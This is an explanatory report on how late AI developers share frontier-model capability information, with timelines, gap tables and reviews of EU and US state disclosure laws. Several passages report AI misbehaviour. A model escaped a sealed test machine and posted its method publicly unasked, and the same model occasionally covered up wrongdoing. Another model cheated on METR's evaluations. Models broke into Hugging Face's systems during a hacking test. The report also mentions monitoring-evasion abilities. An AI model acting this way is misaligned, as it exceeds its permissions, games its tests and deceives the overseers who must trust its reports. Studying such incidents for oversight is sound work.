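# Why AI developers share capability information late, and what follows from it

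## When an AI model's capabilities become known, and to whom

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Developers, the companies that train these models, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They test a model as they develop it, so they usually learn what it can do weeks or months before governments, outside testers or the public do. Capability information means findings about what a model can do, especially what could cause serious harm, and the tests behind those findings. Much of it reaches outsiders only at release, when the developer opens the model to customers or the public.

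Pistillo and Stix (2024) complained in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* that developers share information about capabilities late, "often only at deployment", meaning at release. The two researchers, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the laws, voluntary pledges and company policies of the time. These rarely specified what a developer had to report or set a date for reporting it. When they did set a date, it was too late for the recipient to do much about the risk. In one of the researchers' examples, OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 but did not publish the document describing its risks until August. Whether the complaint still holds in 2026 depends on who is waiting for the information and what they need it for.

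### Tests, frameworks and system cards

A capability evaluation tests whether, and how well, a model can do a given kind of task. Evaluations vary widely in the time and resources they require. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice by an industry-supported non-profit, developers can compare a new model with an older one on automated question sets within days. Checking whether a model removes a specific obstacle to serious harm, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skills, takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if something worrying turns up. The most realistic tests simulate large parts of an attack. For example, novices might work through a safe stand-in for making a biological weapon, some with the model's help and some without, and the gap in their success rates measures what the model adds. The Forum doubts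 that developers could run such tests on every model.

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on such tests and what should follow from them. In it, the developer sets capability thresholds in advance, which are the levels of ability at which it will require stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use a chemical or biological weapon. Sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Twelve had done so by the time METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

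The results come out in a system card, which some developers call a model card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced on 7 April 2026, runs to more than 240 pages. Even a long, detailed card can leave out information that readers need to check its scores. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of that spring. All three gave few examples of the test material and little detail about the exact conditions under which the developer had drawn out the model's performance.

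### From the plan to the latest update

Mythos Preview is a good model to follow through development because Anthropic's system card covers much of that period. Anthropic kept the model from general release, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Before training begins, a developer knows a model's design and computing budget but can only guess at its abilities. According to the Frontier Model Forum, research and testing teams often work together at this point to identify training runs that might produce a jump in ability, such as those with an unusually large computing budget or a significant change to the training algorithm. This helps them plan tests and safeguards, but they still can't tell which particular abilities the model will have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, says that new capabilities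 "sometimes emerge unpredictably".

During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are versions of the unfinished model that it can test or use. Quick automated tests on these give some early warning, and a score far from the pattern of earlier models is a reason to investigate further. But a benchmark may reveal little about a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions, and the Forum acknowledges that nobody can reliably tell what real-world ability a benchmark gain implies. With Mythos Preview, the early signs were strong enough that Anthropic added a new safety check before letting its staff use the model widely. Those signs concerned general ability, and it took further testing to establish that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems on its own.

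Next, post-training turns the raw model into a usable assistant and sharpens particular skills. Since early 2025, a growing share of capability gains has come from this stage and from giving models more computing power during use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Testing a checkpoint from before post-training can therefore badly underestimate what the finished model can do. Developers tend to measure the upper limit of a model's capabilities after training it to follow instructions but before adding safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on evaluations.

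The slowest tests are hard to finish on the latest version of a model. For biological risks, Anthropic ran its automated tests on several checkpoints of Mythos Preview and reported the highest score from each. Its expert red teaming (specialists probing the model for dangerous help) and its trials with human participants took longer, so it ran them on an earlier checkpoint with the safeguards removed. It then used the automated scores to argue that the earlier and later versions were comparable. Some of the most expensive evidence in a system card can therefore predate the model the card describes, which matters when judging how early the developer could have reported it.

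Then the company's own staff start using the model for real work. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect developers to deploy their most advanced systems internally first, partly because they gain so much from automating their own research. They also acknowledge that outsiders know little about the practice.

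Anthropic had previously let staff use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. But it kept Mythos Preview out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen lightweight checks. The team found no sign of coherent hostile goals, and internal use began on 24 February. The worst behaviour became known only afterwards. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one, a tester asked the model to break out of a sealed test computer and send a message. The model did so, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked.

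The 24-hour check had caught none of the most concerning behaviours. Automated testers struggle to imitate very long working sessions, and some of the behaviours were extremely rare: clear cover-ups of wrongdoing appeared in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Anthropic's coding tool. Only heavy use turns up events like that, so a developer that had reported everything it knew on 24 February would have left them out. (Whether internal use can itself cause serious harm is a separate dispute.)

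Developers decide when to bring in outside testers, usually between the late stages of training and release. Under Frontier Model Forum (2025) guidance, member companies engage outside assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several external groups, including government organisations, to test for risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

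The developer released the model on 7 April, exactly six weeks after internal use began, and only to selected partners. Even at this point, a developer's knowledge of a model is far from complete, because performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem the "evaluation gap".

A model's capabilities can also change after release. In May, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which had the same name as the April version but was more capable. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that it completed one of the institute's simulated attacks in six out of ten attempts and a second, which no model had completed before, in three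 out of ten.

### Who finds out, and what they get

*Anthropic's Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (Nextgov, 2026) reports, citing an Anthropic official, that the company briefed senior US government officials on Mythos Preview's full capabilities before any external release. The company's discussions included the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the Commerce Department. This is the company's own account, and it gives no indication of how long before release the briefings took place. If it is accurate, the claim that capabilities become known "only at deployment" was false for the developer's home government in this case. *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that CAISI also runs a voluntary testing programme, which now includes Google, Microsoft and xAI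 as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Other governments had varying access. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model independently, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes it as a step up over previous frontier models. Germany's federal cybersecurity office gained some insight into how the model worked from conversations with Anthropic but could not test it, The Decoder reported. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was about to become the first EU body with access on 1 June, nearly eight weeks after the announcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

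An organization that learns about one model's capabilities before release may not do so for the next. In September Anthropic reportedly released a successor, Mythos 5.1, without letting UK AISI test it first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first such omission for an Anthropic model. The week before, the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its public release. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* raises the possibility that this was a single decision by Anthropic rather than a policy.

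Rival developers also receive capability information. Google, Microsoft and Amazon build their own models and were launch partners in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. OpenAI was not a launch partner, but it could read the system card on 7 April, like everyone else.

These recipients received different kinds of information at different times. The earliest kind is a forecast, which can be wrong and may concern a model that does not exist yet. Raw test scores arrive during or after training and need interpreting. For example, Anthropic had an older set of automated research tasks meant to show that a model could not dramatically speed up AI research. Recent models did so well on these tasks that their scores could no longer settle the question.

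Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgement as well as test scores. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview could not compress two years of AI progress into one. It based this mainly on its experience using the model in daily work, with a survey of 18 people as further evidence, and held the conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". A government official told only that the model had not crossed the threshold would not know what evidence Anthropic relied on or how confident it was.

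Access to the model differs from other forms of disclosure because it lets the recipient produce its own findings. The German office and the British institute both had contact with Anthropic in the spring of 2026, but only the British institute could check what it heard.

### Lead time

Lead time is the interval between when a recipient learns of a capability and when that capability could first cause harm. If the harm is misuse by ordinary members of the public, the public's lead time for Mythos Preview's capabilities was about two months. The public learned what the model could do on 7 April 2026, and the first public-facing model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, came out in June, with guardrails that block certain requests about cybersecurity and biology (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's lead time was more than three months, counted from the start of internal use on 24 February.

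The public's lead time depends on the type of harm. A model can be stolen, or take a damaging action inside the company, before its public launch. If either had happened in March, the harm would have come before the public knew of the model's capabilities.

### Four views on timing

People mostly hold one of four views on when developers should share capability information. Some would keep disclosure at release, in a system card. Pistillo and Stix want developers to tell government institutes as soon as they find a capability, including precursory capabilities, which are simpler abilities that a more dangerous one requires. Others prefer a fixed schedule, such as quarterly reports, regardless of releases. Still others want developers to tell the government in confidence shortly before release. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 takes a similar approach, providing for voluntary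 government access for up to 30 days before release, as Skadden reported in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026).

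## How late outsiders have learned of new capabilities

Pistillo and Stix's complaint is about timing, so it can be checked against dates. The table below covers ten released models and two that their developers had kept in-house, from GPT-4 in 2022 to late November 2026. A cell is empty where the table's sources give no date.

| Model | Training finished, or capability first seen | First internal use | First outside access | Release | System card |
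|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | By August 2022 | | | 14 March 2023 | Dated 10 March 2023 |
| Claude 3 | | | | 4 March 2024 | 4 March 2024 |
| GPT-4o | | | | 14 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 |
| o1-preview | | | | 12 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 |
| GPT-4.5 | | | One week before release | 27 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | | | | March 2025 | April 2025 |
| GPT-5 | | | Four weeks before release | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 |
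| Claude Mythos Preview | | 24 February 2026 | Before release, undated | 7 April 2026 (selected partners) | 7 April 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 | | | Before release, undated | 26 June 2026 (preview) | 26 June 2026; full card 9 July |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 August 2026 | | Before release, undated | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 |
| Unnamed OpenAI model (mathematics) | By 6 October 2026 | | | Unreleased on 24 November 2026 | |
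| "Research" version of Claude | By November 2026 | | | Unreleased on 24 November 2026 | |

Pistillo and Stix collected the 2024 dates and the one on GPT-4's card. Most of the other dates come from developers and outside testers. For Astra, the first date is the night OpenAI decided that it could not rule out the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework, by which time the model already existed.

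For the ten released models, the dates give these gaps in days:

| Model | Developer's first dated knowledge to release | Outside testers' access to release | Release to system card |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | At least 195 | | 0 |
| Claude 3 | | | 0 |
| GPT-4o | | | 86 |
| o1-preview | | | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | | | About three weeks |
| GPT-5 | | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 42 | | 0 |
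| GPT-5.6 | | | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28 | | 0 |

### The public's wait

GPT-4 finished training by the end of August 2022, so OpenAI had the model for at least 195 days before the public could use it or read its system card. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company published the model's system card.

One of these figures is measured from the end of training and the other from the start of internal use. The comparison still holds, because Anthropic gave its staff an early version on 24 February. The final version came later, so it was less than 42 days old when the public read about it. Judging by one model from each of two companies, the public's wait has shrunk a great deal.

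Six weeks is still long enough to matter, and does not seem unusual. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their most advanced models internally for "weeks or months" before a possible release. Anthropic also publishes regular risk reports, separately from its system cards. When the Mythos Preview card came out, the most capable model in the latest risk report was the older Claude Opus 4.6, so someone relying on that report would have had outdated information about what Anthropic's staff were using.

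The public learned of Astra's capabilities much sooner. OpenAI reached its conclusion after a few days of internal tests and published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next morning, 7 August. OpenAI's framework calls the level in question Critical. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

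That first notice contained no scores. The details arrived over the next four weeks:

- On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in some training and said that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold.
- On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and gave some results. Astra had a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent ones. While taking it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.
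- On 3 September, the release date, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) supplied the full evidence.

So the public waited one day for a warning, 26 days for a confirmed rating and 28 days for the evidence behind it. That evidence somewhat changed the earlier account of what Astra could do. The post of 1 September said that Astra had broken into a hardened browser. The card added that Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, against a version lacking some of the usual protections, and needed another 12 hours to break into the official version. The card also included results from Irregular, a security company that tests AI models. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, against 34 for OpenAI's previous model, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

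Astra also shows why the time from discovery to release is a poor measure of openness. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. This lengthened the gap in the table, even though the public knew about the possible danger for nearly all of that time. A company that released a model the day after it finished testing would have a gap of only one day, but outsiders would have had no time to prepare.

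### Late and changing system cards

The clearest case of a late card is GPT-4o's, which OpenAI published 86 days after releasing the model. Google took about three weeks to publish a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. But Anthropic published the Claude 3 card on release day in March 2024, and Pistillo and Stix found that OpenAI did the same with o1-preview that September, five weeks after publishing the GPT-4o card.

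All three 2026 releases in the table came with a card on the first day. GPT-5.6 had two cards, one for the limited preview on 26 June and the full version, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), 13 days later. The apparent improvement since 2024 and 2025 depends entirely on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because every other model in the table has a zero in the last column.

A published card can also look more settled than it is. OpenAI revised the Astra card several times in its first month. On 9 September it clarified which behavioural tests it had built after training, and added that observing no failures did not establish that the model was reliable. On 22 September it corrected some health scores because it had set up the original test wrongly. Anyone who relied on the release-day version therefore had some wrong numbers for 19 days, though these changes look minor beside the Critical rating.

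### Warnings about models still to come

The August notice had precedents. In June 2025, OpenAI announced that its models were approaching the High threshold for biology. A model at High, one level below Critical, can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI says it used the announcement to set out plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing and work with outside experts. About a month later, ChatGPT agent, a version of the company's chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer, became the first product OpenAI treated as High in biology.

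In December 2025, OpenAI gave similar notice about cybersecurity. About two months later, in February 2026, it deployed the first model that it treated as High in that field.

The 2025 notices forecast what level of ability to expect from coming models in general, so a hospital or a software company could start preparing, but they gave no test results that anyone could check. The Astra notice was about a particular model and was based on tests that OpenAI had already run. Its timing suggests that a developer can tell the public about a serious finding within a day, at least when the message is as short as "we cannot rule this out".

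All three notices came from OpenAI, which chose when to give them. OpenAI wrote the Astra notice after a security incident had already drawn attention to its unreleased models. It would be hard to infer from these notices what another developer would do, or what OpenAI would do with a finding that was more embarrassing or easier to misuse.

### Governments and outside testers

Most of the dates needed to work out how late governments learned of new capabilities are missing. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6's capabilities to the US government before launch but did not say when. Anthropic's account of its briefings on Mythos Preview also gives no dates.

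In its notice of 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it "will work with relevant government agencies" and some safety organisations to test Astra. If the agencies started only after that, they had at most 27 days to test the model before its release. The public would then also have heard of the possible danger before any government had tested for it, whereas governments usually test first.

This evidence isn't enough to calculate whether governments now wait longer than they used to. Access to Anthropic's models has been uneven. The EU's cybersecurity agency was due to wait 55 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. The British government's access had worsened by September, when its AI Security Institute, which had tested earlier models, reportedly had no early access to Mythos 5.1.

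Private testers have left slightly better records. METR received a version of GPT-4.5 one week before its release in February 2025, and had four weeks of access to GPT-5 before its release that August. Two models are too few to establish a trend toward earlier access, and METR's report on GPT-5.6 does not include the date its access began.

How much a tester learns depends on more than the length of access. For GPT-4.5, METR had an earlier checkpoint and only some of OpenAI's own test results. The UK institute tested Astra before release. It measured abilities that could help the model evade monitoring, such as solving problems without written reasoning and controlling what its written reasoning contains, but it did not directly test whether the model could evade monitors. According to OpenAI, the institute could not complete the tests in which the model acts over many steps, and the institute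 said that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute could not check whether the final version of the safeguards worked for GPT-5.5, an earlier model. Outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's statement that its own testing had confirmed this.

Testers can depend heavily on the developer even when access is generous, as they did with GPT-5.6. OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final version of Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, along with a version without the usual restrictions and access to the model's unedited reasoning. METR wanted to estimate Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But Sol cheated on the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same way. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating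 counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

METR did not trust either number. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models in software and research, relying partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. It published this conclusion on 26 June, the day of the preview, after OpenAI had reviewed the text. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but also points out that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. So even when someone outside the company learns of a capability early, the public may not be able to.

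### What the table leaves out

The sample of ten released models is small and lopsided. Seven are from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and one from Google, with none from Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro are included because their late cards drew criticism, while the 2026 models are flagships that their developers documented in unusual detail. A random sample of releases could easily look worse, especially if it included smaller updates to existing models.

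The missing dates are a more serious problem. Only Mythos Preview has a date for first internal use, and no model has one for first government access. The Astra card mentions a period of restricted internal use before wider access but gives no dates. OpenAI was publishing mathematical results from Astra before 6 August, so it knew it had an exceptional model for at least the 28 days in the table, and possibly much longer.

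The last gap involves models that are never released. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while working on a test of hacking ability. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and another, which played a key part, had never been released. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had not publicly named this second model and had since deactivated it. Such a model has no release date to measure a delay from, though its capabilities mattered a great deal to Hugging Face. OpenAI did not know about the break-in until a week after it happened, so even a rule requiring immediate disclosure would have produced no disclosure during that week.

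### Results published before the model

Developers sometimes publish what a model has achieved before anyone else can use it, as OpenAI did with Astra. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had revealed the model in a blog post on a Sunday, apparently 2 August. The post announced that Astra had solved ten long-standing mathematical problems for about $2,000 each. The warning about hacking followed five days later, and the system card 32 days later.

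Larger results followed in the autumn. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported that month. In November, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. The mathematician had used an unreleased "research" version of Claude, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026).

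These papers showed outsiders that both companies had models far better at mathematics than earlier ones, in OpenAI's case at least seven weeks before a release. Outsiders still could not see how good either model was at hacking or biology, or how it behaved when left to work alone. Mills mentions no published safety tests for either model. This is weak evidence that none were published, because the companies may have released something that Mills had no reason to describe in a news report. But neither case, as reported, resembles Astra's, in which a warning and then a full card followed the mathematics within five weeks.

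It is unclear how worried anyone should be by a proof alone, because mathematical ability does not establish that a model can break into a computer. OpenAI based its conclusion about Astra's hacking ability on separate tests. An outsider could not have inferred the results of those tests from the earlier proofs, but the proofs would have given a government good reason to ask about hacking.

Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, so a model that stays in-house may never get one. Mythos Preview was a partial exception. Anthropic published a card for it without making it generally available, which the company had not done before, and said it still considered it important to document the model's capabilities.

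## What laws and commitments require, and at what point

OpenAI gave its one-day warning about Astra by choice. No law in force in December 2026 requires a developer to report promptly that a model has crossed one of the developer's own capability thresholds. Most existing duties apply when a model is released. The main exceptions are that developers must notify the EU that a very large model exists or is coming, and must send California confidential summaries of the risks of internal use.

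### Promises and a revoked order

The White House secured voluntary commitments from leading AI companies in July 2023, and more companies joined that September. The companies promised to publish a report on every significant new public release, covering their safety tests and, where they could responsibly disclose them, the results of dangerous capability evaluations. They did not have to report on models they kept in-house. The commitments also set no deadline for the reports, so OpenAI did not miss one when it published GPT-4o's system card late. Pistillo and Stix found the same weakness in Canada's 2023 code of conduct, the G7's Hiroshima code and the OECD's AI principles. All three call for information about capabilities, but none calls for it before release.

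President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, went further by directing the Commerce Secretary to make developers of powerful models hand over the results of red-team tests. A Commerce Department bureau then proposed a rule that would require quarterly reports and allow follow-up questions on matters beyond those results. Under that rule, the government would have learned of a serious finding within about three months, whether or not the developer had released the model. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

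In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made in Seoul, companies agreed to publish safety frameworks and to tell others how they handle risk. In Commitment VII, signatories promise "public transparency" and to share more detailed information with "trusted actors", such as their home governments, "as appropriate". The commitment sets no deadline and doesn't specify what information to share, and each company judges what is appropriate, so it is hard to see how anyone could prove a breach.

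Some companies filled in details themselves. According to Pistillo and Stix, Anthropic's 2024 policy was to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than the company's standard at the time. OpenAI promised scorecards of each model's risks but set no dates, and Google DeepMind was still exploring how to alert others when a model reached a threshold.

### The EU: a notice about size, then a report at release

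The EU's AI Act sets the earliest legal deadline. *Article 52*, as published by the European Commission with amendments up to 27 July 2026, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model has high-impact capabilities or the developer knows that it will have them. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

Developers can usually meet this duty by counting the computation used in training, rather than by reporting what the model can do. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the threshold given in CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Developers can tell in advance that they will cross it because they plan training runs well ahead and allocate the computing power up front, as Mishcon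 de Reya's *Recital 112* notes. The European Commission's *General FAQ* tells them to notify the Commission "when developing" such a model. The Commission may therefore receive the notice before the model is finished, many months before release.

The notification only needs to include what shows that the model meets the condition, which for most developers could be a single number. The developer does not have to say whether the model can help someone make a pathogen. A developer that wants an exemption has to argue that its model poses no systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models), and would probably have to reveal more. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade-secret protection, so the public might learn from the list that a model exists. Article 52 sets no date for adding a model to it.

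The detailed information comes later, through a Code of Practice that developers can sign as one way of meeting their duties under the Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, ask signatories for a Model Report on each model. It goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, and must include:

- all evaluation results that bear on the model's systemic risks, with an account of how the developer ran and scored each test
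- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each of those tests
- the developer's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- any available reports from outside evaluators.

The samples would fix one of the faults that reviewers found in the 2025 system cards, but only for the AI Office. The public gets a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk.

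The developer must submit the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. If the AI Office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it sends an interim version without delay. After that, a developer must update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless their capabilities are unchanged or a more capable model is less than a month away.

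Signatories also have to run quick tests throughout development, for example whenever training reaches a certain amount of computation. But they don't have to send anyone the results at the time. A company could comply with the Code and still know about a dangerous capability months before the AI Office did.

The AI Office receives two forecasts earlier. Each signatory must estimate in its safety framework when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has reached, and must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of approving it. In each Model Report, the signatory must also describe, in general terms, how later and more advanced models may differ from the current one. An official who read both documents carefully might anticipate a dangerous capability, but would not learn from them when a model had actually developed it.

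Serious incidents have their own reporting deadlines, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

Developers have had to comply with this part of the Act since 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to request information, gain access to models and order recalls began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Between those dates, the EU amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the package delayed many duties for "high-risk" AI systems and expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. The package did not change the two-week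 deadline, which has the same wording that Pistillo and Stix quoted in 2024.

### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* estimates that only a handful of models exceed the compute threshold today but that about 30 will by 2027.

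A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A system card with this information is enough, so the law mostly requires what the leading companies were already doing on release day.

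To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview fits that definition, but letting outsiders test a model does not. Publishing a model's output does not seem to count either, so OpenAI did not have to report on the unreleased model behind its October mathematics manuscripts.

SB 53 also imposes a duty that does not depend on a model's release. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model. The summaries are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. They are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

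Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, whereas the EU Code requires developers to report a theft within five days even if nobody is hurt. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. An alarming test score is not an incident under either set of rules.

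New York's RAISE Act is very similar but is not yet in force. Governor Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and its amendments on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Section 1421 Transparency requirements* (2026) contains the same requirement to publish a report at or before release.

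New York's reporting rules are somewhat stricter than California's. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. As in California, developers must submit summaries on internal use every three months, but in New York the state has to agree to any other schedule.

New York also requires large developers to register. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that registration opened in November, with a deadline of 1 January. According to the New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the form covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts. It does not require the company to list its models.

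The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. Even for the smallest "large" developer, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, so bad publicity may worry these companies more.

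Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DWT, describes the same basic template, with transparency reports before release and 72 hours to report incidents. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits start a year later. Illinois is the first of the three states to require audits. Each year from 2028, an independent auditor must check whether the developer is complying with the law, and will therefore examine claims that regulators in California and New York have to take largely on trust.

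### Federal pre-emption

Federal law could still override these state laws. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order did not itself override any state law, which would take a court or Congress. Congress had passed no general law on private AI systems by 4 November 2026, according to 張's *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (2026), a Chinese-language news report on the New York law. Illinois's governor later signed SB 315 despite the administration's strong opposition, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

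California and New York can accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of their own rules on incident reports. DWT notes that Illinois would accept a federal standard only if it also required audits at least as rigorous as the state's own.

### Three gaps around internal use

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how the EU rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a federal bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 deal with models that a company uses only internally. It identifies three gaps.

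It is often unclear whether internal use triggers any duty. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* interprets the Act as excluding models that a company uses for research and development before placing them on the market. Kwon and Casper think the Act covers most internal use. They argue that when a company builds a model into a working system for its own use in the EU, this legally counts as placing the model on the market. If they are right, the Model Report should be due when internal use begins, but elsewhere in their paper they assume that the AI Office will not receive one for a model that is only used internally. They acknowledge that key boundaries in the Act are untested.

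California and New York require a developer's framework to explain how the developer reviews risks before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", but neither state defines "extensively". That matters less for the summaries, because the clause requiring them does not use the word, and the duty depends on whether the developer has made an assessment. The federal bill would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, but its ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only once a model left the developer's custody.

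**One-off assessment of systems that keep changing.** A company has to freeze a version of a model before selling it, but has less reason to freeze one for its own staff. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a developer assesses in January and then adjusts daily through February, with further training, new tools and new workflows. By March it may be much more capable, though no single change looked important enough to report. The EU Code requires an update when the developer judges that something has "materially undermined" its case that the risk is acceptable. The US states let each developer write and apply its own criteria for a substantial change.

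A model kept inside a company generates none of the complaints, reviews and news stories that outsiders can see about a product on the market. The power to demand documents is of little use to officials who don't know the model exists. New York's register will list the companies officials can ask, but not the models those companies are running. Incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong. The quarterly summaries arrive earlier, but neither California nor New York requires companies to hand over the underlying test data.

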